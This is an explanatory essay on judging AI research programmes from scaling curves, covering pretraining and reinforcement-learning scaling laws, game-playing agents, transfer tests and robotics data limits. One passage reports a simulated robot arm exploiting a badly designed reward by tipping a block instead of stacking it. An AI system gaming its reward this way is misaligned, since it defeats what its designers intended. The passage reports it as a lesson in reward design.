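*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the data, disputed how precisely Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated their 2022 formula. Their rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run. Leading models now exceed the rule's ratio by up to 100 times, according to Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026).

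### How a good-looking curve can mislead

The floor or bend may lie outside the measured range. A plateau inside the range can also mislead, because it may be caused by something the researchers held fixed, such as model size. In the Baidu experiments, a speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while larger models continued to improve. Bad settings can also bend a curve. The team's language models drifted above the expected line on the larger datasets, and retuning them usually closed much of the gap.

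Curves can also bend in the favourable direction. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reported the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to them. The loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Extending the old line by nine months would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02, while the new line gives 0.12. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) took the data as evidence against the common belief that gains from pretraining had levelled off.

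These losses are plotted against dates, so the bend does not show that the relation between compute and loss changed. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the bend appeared because OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem and released two years of accumulated research at once. The steep part would then be a period of catching up, and a poor guide to 2027.

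A model's loss may also fall without the model gaining useful skills. Dario Amodei, who worked on the early GPT models at OpenAI and now leads Anthropic, recalls in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that models that got better at predicting a narrow collection of fiction improved little on other tasks. They improved broadly only when trained on a wide range of internet text.

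Even with broad text, a model's loss does not always match its skill. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on that article, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, at 0.876, but scored only 137, so ranking the two by loss would have put the weaker model first.

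Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas most useful work takes many tokens. METR researchers proposed in December 2026 that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This is still a hypothesis, but it might explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026 while general capability indices did not.

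The choice of score can produce an apparent jump. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the examiner gives credit only when all ten are right. The score is then *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A researcher who plots only the score sees years of failure and then a breakthrough. The jump is still real for a user, since a program with nine correct lines out of ten may not run at all, but a researcher who plots *p* can see progress much earlier.

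The Baidu team saw a milder case. When the same image models could name five candidate labels instead of one, the exponent for their error rate changed from 0.31 to 0.49. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has equal units across its range, so the measure itself may create the appearance of a "big leap" or a "wall". He is right that this weakens claims about the size of an improvement. It matters less for a forecast that a system will pass a fixed test, because a forecaster can check the result without knowing how much ability each point represents.

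Uneven tuning is the hardest fault for outsiders to detect. A team that tries a hundred settings for its own method and one for a rival's will usually get a better curve for its own. The fault can also grow with scale, because settings that suit a small model may not suit a large one, and few teams have the budget to repeat the search at every size.

### Curves for reinforcement learning on language models

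Until recently, researchers had no comparable way to forecast the reinforcement learning stage. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for one. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and measured how often it solved 1,000 problems kept out of training. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

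*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ)

*R* is the pass rate after training with compute *C*, *R*₀ is the rate at the start and *A* is the ceiling. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how sharply the curve rises.

An invented example shows how easy it is to miss the ceiling. Suppose the pass rate starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours and *B* = 1. The model then passes 24% of problems after 100 GPU-hours, 40% after 1,000 and 56% after 10,000. These three points lie on a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Extending that line predicts 73% at 100,000 GPU-hours, but the true curve gives just under 60%. Amodei says that Anthropic sees performance rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training on a wide range of reinforcement learning tasks. This is encouraging for the range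 Anthropic has measured, but the middle of an S-curve also looks straight on this scale.

Khatri and colleagues tested their formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one long run, and its forecast closely matched the results up to 100,000. With a larger model, they fitted it to 16,000 GPU-hours and checked its forecast up to 45,000. Both forecasts succeeded, but they extended the curve by a factor of only two or three, whereas the 2020 study of pretraining covered a hundred-million-fold range of compute. The researchers also left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the fit less stable.

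The study found that methods which look better on a small budget can be worse on a large one. Some choices only made learning faster, while others changed the ceiling that performance approaches. In the clearest example of a changed ceiling, the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model calculated slightly different probabilities. Doing the last step of the calculation more precisely raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Before this fix, someone could have fitted the curve competently and concluded that the approach would stall at 52%.

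The ceiling also applies only to one model and one set of training data. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, notes that the larger model matched and then passed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Later work examines how to divide a compute budget within this stage. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), for example, covers the compute used to generate trial answers.

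### When better algorithms move the curve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute or data they need to reach the same performance. If a new method needs a sixth of the compute, 6*C* replaces *C* in the scaling law and the whole curve shifts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated gains of about sixfold a year. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (May 2025) put the recent rate at somewhat below threefold a year for pretraining loss and about 4.5-fold for useful tasks, where reinforcement learning and better data also help.

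At such rates, a graph of successive models can make compute look much more effective than it is. In the worked example's pure power law, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 10%. If a laboratory uses ten times the compute for its next model and also makes its methods six times more efficient, it has in effect used 60 times the compute, and the loss falls by 17%. A reader who counts only the hardware will credit the whole 17% to the tenfold increase. That reader's forecast will be too optimistic if the methods stop improving, and too pessimistic if they keep improving while compute stays flat.

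Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the scale of the training runs used to measure it. Patel and Han combined public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations. They found a 12-fold gain in efficiency from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models. Together these multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year, far below the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The small scale may explain much of the difference. Some methods help large runs much more than small ones, and others make large runs possible. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that the Transformer is in the first group. Data quality, however, may matter most for small models because they have limited capacity.

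In an article written from inside a leading laboratory and reported by 机器之心, Kaplan said that algorithmic progress had become the main source of growth in capability, and that a model's loss was a much better guide to its ability than its total training compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan expects that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single training run.

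Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating data. This makes the effects of more compute and better algorithms hard to separate. A laboratory buys computers, uses them to find a better algorithm, and then needs less compute for the final run. Slow progress is therefore a weaker reason for a funder to abandon an approach if hardly anyone has tried to improve its methods.

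### How far ahead to trust a curve

An appraiser can work through these checks before relying on an extrapolation.

1. Look at the horizontal axis. If it shows dates, the curve mixes compute, data, algorithms and company decisions, and extending it assumes that all of them continue as before.
2. Hide the largest runs, fit the curve to the rest, and see whether it predicts the hidden results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares candidate trends in a similar way, by how well they predict data left out of the fit. A cautious rule is to extrapolate no further, in multiples of compute, than the curve has already predicted correctly. The two measurements in the worked example have tested no forecast, so they justify no extrapolation.
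3. Fit the data with and without a floor. If the two answers would lead to different decisions, the data cannot yet support either decision.
4. List what the researchers held fixed, such as model size, data or training schedule, and ask whether a plateau could come from one of these.
5. Find out how much tuning each method received, and whether the researchers repeated it at larger sizes.
6. Check on several existing models that a better score on the curve goes with better performance on the task that matters. For an all-or-nothing task, plot partial success as well.
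7. Work out what the next informative run would cost. If it is cheap compared with the commitment under discussion, run it first.

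## Checking whether success carries over: reinforcement learning in games

A performance curve forecasts results on the task it measures. The case for training agents on games depended on how they would perform on other tasks, since few people wanted a better Breakout player for its own sake. In Lakatos's terms, the programme's hard core was the claim that an agent learning by trial and error in rich enough environments would acquire general ability. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) set the goal of a single agent that could use its experience of some games and programs to master unfamiliar ones quickly. In *Issue 19* of his newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark (2016) took the effort his OpenAI colleagues had put into Universe as a sign that environments and computation mattered more than fixed datasets.

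This hard core contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a single, general learning method can master many games if it trains from scratch on each. The second is that a single, general agent will learn new games faster because it has played old ones. Nearly all the famous results support only the first claim.

### One method, many games

In 2013 a team at DeepMind, a London laboratory, trained neural networks to play seven Atari video games from the screen image and the score. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a method called Q-learning. For each screen *s* and joystick action *a*, the network estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward it can expect from then on. After the agent acts, receives a reward *r* and sees a new screen *s*′, the training target is

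*y* = *r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available next, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training then shrinks the squared gap between *y* and *Q*(*s*, *a*). Suppose γ is 0.9, a move earns nothing at once, and the network expects 10 points from the best action on the next screen. The target is 9, so if the network had estimated 5, training raises the estimate. In this way value spreads backwards from the points to the moves that led to them.

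The team used the same network design and settings for all seven games. The method beat earlier ones on six and a human expert on three. By 2015 DeepMind had extended the method to 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that it beat earlier learning methods on 43 of them and reached over 75% of a professional player's level on more than half.

The Atari work also corrected an earlier judgement. Two decades before, a program called TD-Gammon had learned to play backgammon at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers concluded that the approach worked only in backgammon, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore.

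### Opponents of the right strength

An agent learns little from an opponent it always beats or always loses to. If wins and losses are equally likely, each result carries one bit of information, whereas if the agent wins 99% of the time, a result carries about 0.08 bits on average. Self-play solves this by having the agent play copies of itself, which stay about equally strong because they improve at the same rate. It also requires no records of human games. However, the agent may forget how to beat strategies that its latest copy no longer uses, so developers often include older copies among the opponents.

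AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned largely from millions of moves by human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned only from self-play. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that it reached superhuman strength within a few days, after about five million games, and won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) described learning without human input as a long-standing ambition of AI research.

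AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its network estimates the probability that each move in a position is best and the likely result of the game. A search uses those estimates to explore many continuations, and usually finds better moves than the network alone. After the game, training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices and its estimated result towards the actual one. The improved network then guides the next search.

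Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. It won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the rest. The training took more computation than four hours suggests, because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games, for a total of about 20,000 chip-hours. More importantly for the programme's larger claim, the team trained a separate instance for each game, so nothing AlphaZero learned about chess helped it to play shogi.

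### What more compute bought in Dota 2

Dota 2 looked closer to the real world than Go did. Two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes, each team sees only part of the map, and a program makes about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 150 moves in Go. Reinforcement learning showed promise in Dota 2 early on. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), OpenAI's Szymon Sidor recalled that a bot trained this way, after a week or two of work, beat one that a good engineer had spent about three months writing by hand.

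OpenAI Five, the program for the full team game, trained for 180 days spread over ten months. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that training used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, so the total is about 6.7 × 10²² operations. In April 2019 the program beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

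It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. That figure includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. Without them, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it.

OpenAI Five played a more limited version of the game than professionals do, with 17 of the 117 characters and without items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules determined its purchases, and it received the state of the game as data instead of images of the screen. Team members also used their knowledge of the game to add rewards for gold, kills and damaged buildings. In a small experiment that rewarded only the final result, the agent still learned to beat a scripted bot, though much more slowly.

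Performance rose during training. In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost both its games at Dota's main tournament, but from October onwards it won all 12 of its listed games against professional teams. The improvement came from better settings and code as well as more compute. A new agent trained from scratch with the final settings and code used about a fifth of the compute and won over 98% of its games against the original. Adding machines brought diminishing returns. About eight times as many machines made early training roughly 2.5 times faster, so reaching the same skill took about 3.2 times the compute.

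DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played another complex game, StarCraft II, first learned to imitate human games. This alone let it beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time, according to Google DeepMind (2019). The company then trained a league of agents with different strategies against each other. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that the final version ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players in the full game.

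### What the victories left out

Most useful tasks have neither the simulator nor the clear score that made these games suitable for reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Alex Irpan (2018) made the best-known case against drawing broad conclusions from the victories. He worked on reinforcement learning for robots at Google and believed in its future. But when people asked whether it could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought that answer was right at least 70% of the time.

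Part of his case was that reinforcement learning needed too much practice. The best Atari method of 2017 needed 18 million frames, or about 83 hours of play, to match people on the median game, whereas most people pick up an Atari game in minutes. Methods were improving quickly, since the previous record had been 70 million frames. But a robot can't easily practise for 83 hours on every small task.

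Rewards were also hard to design. Researchers who wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to tip the block over instead of stacking it. Training was unreliable too. Irpan trained an agent ten times to balance a pendulum, changing only the random seed, and counted the method as working even though three of the runs failed.

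The most damaging evidence against the general agent was that small changes could break a trained one. Irpan describes pairs of agents that learned laser tag by playing each other. Each pair performed well together, but agents from different training runs played badly against each other, even though the runs differed only in their random starting values. Scientific American (2016) quoted the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo on agents that had learned to navigate a maze: "If you change the colour of the maze, the system is completely lost". The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* attributed the problem to learning from scratch, which it compared to learning a board game by losing thousands of times without asking what the aim is.

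When OpenAI launched Universe, it said that existing agents did not carry experience over to new tasks. Only 100 of the platform's 1,000 Flash games had a usable reward, and OpenAI promised a benchmark for transfer within weeks. Irpan had heard that Universe proved too difficult and that little came of it. This is hearsay, and even if true it is weak evidence against transfer. Universe agents also had to cope with network delays, missing scores and tasks where random actions almost never earned a reward, so they could fail for reasons unrelated to transfer.

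Some of the objections later weakened. Tessler's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, written about two years after Irpan's essay, argues that researchers had addressed most of the problems Irpan raised, with methods that needed less data, learned rewards from people's preferences or coped better with unfamiliar settings. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) records that a new agent succeeded in 57 Atari games in 2020. But the agent was again tested on games it had practised, so the result didn't show whether that practice would help it play a 58th.

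### How to run a transfer test

A direct test needs a set of training games and a set of held-out games that the researchers do not use for tuning. One agent practises on the training games and then starts a held-out game. Another agent of the same design starts the held-out game from nothing. If the fresh agent needs *F*₀ frames to reach a chosen score and the experienced agent needs *F*₁, the transfer ratio is

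*T* = *F*₀ / *F*₁.

A ratio of 1 means experience made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means it slowed learning. If the fresh agent needs 18 million frames and the experienced one needs 6 million, *T* is 3. The experienced agent saves 12 million frames per game, so if its earlier practice took 120 million frames, it would take ten new games to make up for that practice.

Each comparison needs many runs. If 30% of runs fail by bad luck, as in Irpan's pendulum runs, there is a 42% chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) that one of two runs of the same method will fail and the other succeed. The researchers should also choose held-out games at several distances from the training games, and repeat the experiment with 10, 100 and 1,000 training games to see whether training on more games helps. The programme's supporters and critics could have agreed in 2017 on how to interpret the results.

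| Result | What it would have suggested |
|---|---|
| *T* is well above 1 on unfamiliar kinds of game and rises with the number of training games | Rich environments do produce a general agent |
| *T* is above 1 only for new colours or levels of familiar games | Varied practice makes agents sturdier, but not general |
| *T* stays near 1 however many games the agent practises | The general agent needs something that games do not supply |
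| *T* is high only for agents that first learned from human data | General ability comes mainly from the human data |

The Dota project provides a little evidence about transfer between versions of one game. Whenever the game or the network changed, the team adapted the existing agent instead of starting again, which saved a great deal of time. But after more than twenty such changes, that agent levelled off below one trained from scratch. A flaw in the team's method for adapting the network might explain the difference, but the result doesn't support the idea that a longer training history makes an agent better at learning.

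### The return of reinforcement learning

There were hints that human data and reinforcement learning worked well together. AlphaGo and AlphaStar both began by imitating people. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning failed on some browser tasks in Universe, but imitating human demonstrations worked. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told Y Combinator about a Dota bot that copied how human players block the path of their own soldiers, and sometimes zigzagged when no soldiers were there. A colleague then refined it with reinforcement learning, and it became very good at the manoeuvre. Irpan suggested using reinforcement learning only as a final stage, after another method had done the early learning. He deserves limited credit for the forecast because it was one of nine possible futures he listed.

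In 2024, developers began applying this recipe to language models on a large scale. OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, described a similar method in its January 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment, DeepSeek gave a pretrained model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for answering correctly and for following a required format. This stage of training included no worked solutions. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

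Pretraining removes much of the problem of rare rewards. A pretrained model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, and training can then reinforce the successful attempts. An agent that picks at random among 50 keys would need about 10¹⁷ attempts, on average, to type a particular ten-character answer.

Mathematics also suits the method, because software can check a formal proof as strictly as the rules of Go determine the winner of a game. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a companion geometry program solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score.

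Two years later, the results extended from contests to research. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it made headway on roughly one in eleven, mostly from a single prompt. An OpenAI system also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof's construction is completely new. These results come from whole systems, so they don't show how much each stage of training contributed.

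### Right but early, or a different programme?

One reading of this history is that the games programme was right and only lacked compute. The best argument for continuing it is the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by Richard Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. They argue that high-quality human data is running out, and that a system that imitates people cannot go far beyond what people know. They say agents should instead learn over long periods from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards that come from the world, such as heart rate or exam results. They point out that AlphaProof began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more.

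Sutton goes further than many who accept that argument. He told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that language models learn to mimic people and have no real goal, so they are a poor foundation for learning from experience. His new company, Oak Lab, is based on that view.

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 victory shows that human data can be unnecessary where an exact simulator exists. It does not show that an agent could learn medicine or law that way, because nobody has a simulator for either. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture suggests that a system that starts from human text can still reach new ideas.

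The other reading, which fits the general agent better, is that the programme succeeded only after its supporters dropped the assumption that agents should learn from scratch. Universe's designers expected broad ability to come from a wide range of environments. So far it has come mostly from predicting text, which the programme's hard core gave them no reason to expect. If compute had been all that was missing, an agent with 2026 compute and no pretraining should do well on unfamiliar tasks, but none of the leading general-purpose systems was built that way. Web agents failed in 2016 and began to work once they started from a language model.

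The claim about a general method has held up much better. Trial and error with a clear reward worked in Atari, then in Go, Dota and mathematical proof, and it kept producing results that imitation alone had not. A funder in 2018 who rightly doubted that games would produce a general agent would still have been wrong to end all work on reinforcement learning. OpenAI later used PPO, the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five, to train language models on people's preferences.

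Oak Lab could still change the verdict on learning from scratch by building an agent that starts without human text and whose transfer ratio keeps rising as it gains experience.

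## Finding the input that will run short: robotics

An approach stops improving when one of its inputs stops growing, so an appraiser should ask early which input will run short first. In robotics that input was experience. An agent learning Dota 2 can play as many games as its developers have computers to run, but a robot learning to pick up a stapler needs several seconds on a physical machine for each attempt. Laboratories could collect experience from real robots, which give accurate data but are slow and break, or from simulators, which give cheap and nearly unlimited practice in a world that differs from the real one.

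### Practice on real machines

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes a large attempt at the first way. Over two months, between 6 and 14 robot arms at Google made about 800,000 attempts to pick household and office objects out of bins. A network used the camera image to estimate the chance that a given movement would end in a successful grasp, and the system repeatedly chose the most promising movement. The robots labelled their own data, for example by comparing pictures of the bin before and after dropping whatever they held. People only had to swap the objects and switch the system on.

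The trained system failed in 20% of attempts with unfamiliar objects, compared with 35% for a hand-designed system. The team also retrained the trained system on only the earliest data, which gives a small scaling curve for robot experience. The failure rates below are for emptying a bin in 30 attempts.

| Share of the grasp attempts | Training images | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| About an eighth | 182,249 | 47.5% |
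| A quarter | 407,729 | 36.7% |
| Half | 900,162 | 25.0% |
| All | 2,898,410 | 17.5% |

A power law through the first and last rows has an exponent of about 0.48, so halving the failure rate takes a little over four times as many attempts. That is steeper than Baidu's main curves for speech, images and text. But reaching a 1% failure rate would take about 310 million attempts, or 65 years with the same robots. This extrapolation is very unreliable, since the data cover only an eightfold range and the later attempts were of better quality. Still, it shows that a steep curve is little help when collecting the data takes so long.

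Better algorithms reduced the need for data. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used a form of Q-learning, the method behind the Atari agents, on 580,000 grasps from seven robots and another 28,000 from a final round of tuning. The system picked up unfamiliar objects in 96% of attempts. The 2016 method succeeded in only 78% in the same test, although it had trained on 900,000 grasps. Because the new system learned to maximise success at the end of an attempt, it also learned useful preparatory moves, such as knocking over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to lift. When emptying a bin, it succeeded in 88% of the first 20 attempts but 76% of the first 30, because the last objects were often small and stuck in a corner.

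Neither project showed that a robot could use this practice for a different job. Levine and colleagues warned that their system had grasped objects only on flat surfaces and probably would not work on shelves or with a very different robot.

### A data budget

A rough budget shows how far such a project could grow:

examples per year = robots × attempts per hour × hours per year × decisions per attempt

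Kalashnikov and colleagues report about 800 robot-hours of data collection over four months. That works out at 725 grasps an hour, or one every five seconds, which seems fast for attempts of up to 20 decisions. The table is based on this rate and on the full 20 decisions for every attempt, so it probably overstates how many decisions the robots made.

| | At the project's own pace | Running day and night |
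|---|---|---|
| Robots | 7 | 7 |
| Grasps per robot-hour | 725 | 725 |
| Hours per robot per year | 343 | 8,760 |
| Grasps per year | 1.7 million | 44 million |
| Decisions per year | 35 million | 890 million |

OpenAI's first GPT, from the same year, was trained on about 7,000 books. Assuming 100,000 words per book, that is 700 million words, each an example to predict. In a year, the seven robots would have produced a twentieth as many examples at their actual pace, or slightly more than 700 million if they had run day and night. A funder who made only this calculation in 2018 might have decided to buy more robots.

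The comparison looks worse for robots once it includes growth in training data. By January 2020, OpenAI was training language models on up to 23 billion tokens. The seven robots would have needed 26 years without a break to produce as many decisions, and a laboratory would have needed about 180 robots to do it in a year. To get more data, the language researchers could download more text, but a robotics team has to buy, house and repair more robots.

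Counting a word and a robot's decision as equal is also crude. A camera image contains far more information than a word, but successive images in a grasp look much alike. All 580,000 grasps taught the same skill with about a thousand objects, while even a collection of romance and fantasy novels covers a wide range of situations. Variety was probably the more serious shortage, and a count of examples doesn't measure it.

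### Practice in simulation

OpenAI's robotics team mostly took the second way. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a series of requested positions. Their computers produced about two years of simulated practice every hour. But the simulator treated the fingers and block as perfectly rigid and ignored the tendons that move the real hand. A network can learn to depend on such errors and then fail on the robot.

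The team's remedy was domain randomisation, which means training a network in many simulated worlds that differ at random. If those worlds vary enough, the network may be able to handle the real one as just another variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues had already used the method for vision in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a network on simulated scenes with random, unrealistic textures, and it could then locate real objects to within 1.5 centimetres.

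For the hand, the simulator drew a new set of physical properties at the start of each attempt. It multiplied the weights of the object and the robot's parts by anything from 0.5 to 1.5, for instance, and friction by 0.7 to 1.3. Ordinary training looks for behaviour π that earns a high reward *R*(π, *w*) in one simulated world *w*. Domain randomisation looks for behaviour with a high average reward over the whole distribution *P* of worlds:

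maximise E[*R*(π, *w*)], with *w* drawn from *P*.

The network also had a memory, so it could infer the properties of its environment and adjust to them. In 80% of cases, its memory showed whether a simulated block was larger or smaller than average after the network had handled it for five seconds.

On the real hand, the network trained with all the randomisation made a median of 13 correct rotations in a row over ten trials, while the network trained without any had a median of zero. In simulation, the fully randomised network reached 50, the most the test allowed, so much of the gap between simulation and reality remained. Randomisation also increased the simulated practice needed from three years to about 100. This turned part of a data problem into a compute problem, which suited OpenAI.

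Randomising the simulation worked only for the differences that somebody had thought to vary. The robot hand could rotate a ball only a few times, and the researchers suspected this was because they had not varied how objects roll. A block sometimes caught on a screw hole that the simulator didn't include.

### The Rubik's cube, by difficulty

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, let software decide how much to vary the simulation. Training began in one simulated world, based on measurements of the real robot. The software repeatedly tested the network with one property of the simulation set to the edge of its range, then widened the range if the network did well or narrowed it if it did badly. By the end, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, although the real hand would only operate at 9.8.

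An ordinary program worked out which moves would solve the cube, so the network only had to carry them out. Each move was either a turn of the top face or a flip of the whole cube. The team tested each network ten times on the real hand.

| Training and sensing | Half scramble (22 moves) | Full scramble (43 moves) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 0% | 0% |
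| Automatic ranges, several months and more compute | 60% | 20% |
| Same network, with cameras alone reading the cube | 20% | 0% |

In the first three rows, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. The full scramble was about as hard as a cube can be, and most scrambles need fewer moves. The 20% success rate comes from two successes in ten trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. If each move had the same, independent chance of success, a 20% success rate over 43 moves would imply about 96% per move. Solving such a cube nine times in ten would require about 99.8% per move, so the team would have had to cut the failure rate per move about fifteenfold.

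The best network had practised for about 13,000 simulated years, which compute could supply. The next task, the cube, also needed human work, as engineers built a simulated model of 26 pieces with 66 ways to move. Skills also depended on a particular set-up. When the team reran the 2018 block network after changing the robot and the simulator, its median fell from 13 rotations to 2.

### Could OpenAI have seen the shortage coming?

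OpenAI gave two explanations for closing the team. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that other methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, were bringing faster progress in its reinforcement learning research. Zaremba, the cofounder who announced the closure, emphasized data more. He said OpenAI made "gigantic progress" wherever it had data, and that a lack of it was holding robotics back. The team had believed it "could go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning", meaning data from the system's own practice. He had since come to think that pretraining gave a model, figuratively speaking, "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'".

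Anyone who read the team's papers knew beforehand about part of the shortage, the scarcity of physical practice. In 2018 Andrychowicz and colleagues described a dilemma in which learning needed millions of samples, too many for a physical robot, but training only in simulation transferred badly. A year later, Akkaya and colleagues wrote on their second page that real data was "hard and expensive to acquire".

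It was much harder to know whether simulation would make up for the shortage, and in 2019 the evidence was encouraging. Networks trained with more variation in the simulator did better on the real robot, and the best network's median on the block task rose to 42 rotations. A funder who saw these results had good reason to continue.

A better warning was how much more work each new task took. In 2018 the block network needed more training to handle an eight-sided prism, and then managed a median of only 5 rotations. It failed with the ball, and the cube took another year. These results suggested that the network was learning about particular objects and little that would help with the next one. Someone judging the project could have seen this without knowing the remedy. Zaremba named the remedy only after pretraining had worked in OpenAI's language models, so that part of his explanation relies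 heavily on hindsight.

### What pretrained models supplied

Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and language instructions into movements. Developers build these models from ones pretrained on text and images, so a robot doesn't have to learn from its own practice what a bracket looks like or what "put it in the left-hand box" means.

Bob McGrew, who worked on OpenAI's Rubik's cube project and later led research there, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that this gives robots "a head start". His team spent years on one problem, while the company Physical Intelligence could spend months on many, including folding laundry and packing egg crates. The comparison is casual, and solving the cube with a robot hand was an unusually delicate task. But the time needed for each additional task is the right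 thing to compare, and by his account it has fallen a lot.

Google DeepMind's recent models fit that account. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) introduced a model for controlling a robot's whole body. Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November, and InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) lists faster learning among the new model's aims. Google tested it on more than 200 real tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. 凤凰网 reports that success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the task, and that the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. It is hard to judge reliability from these gains without the starting rates, since a robot that improved from 20% to 40% on a task would still fail more often than not.

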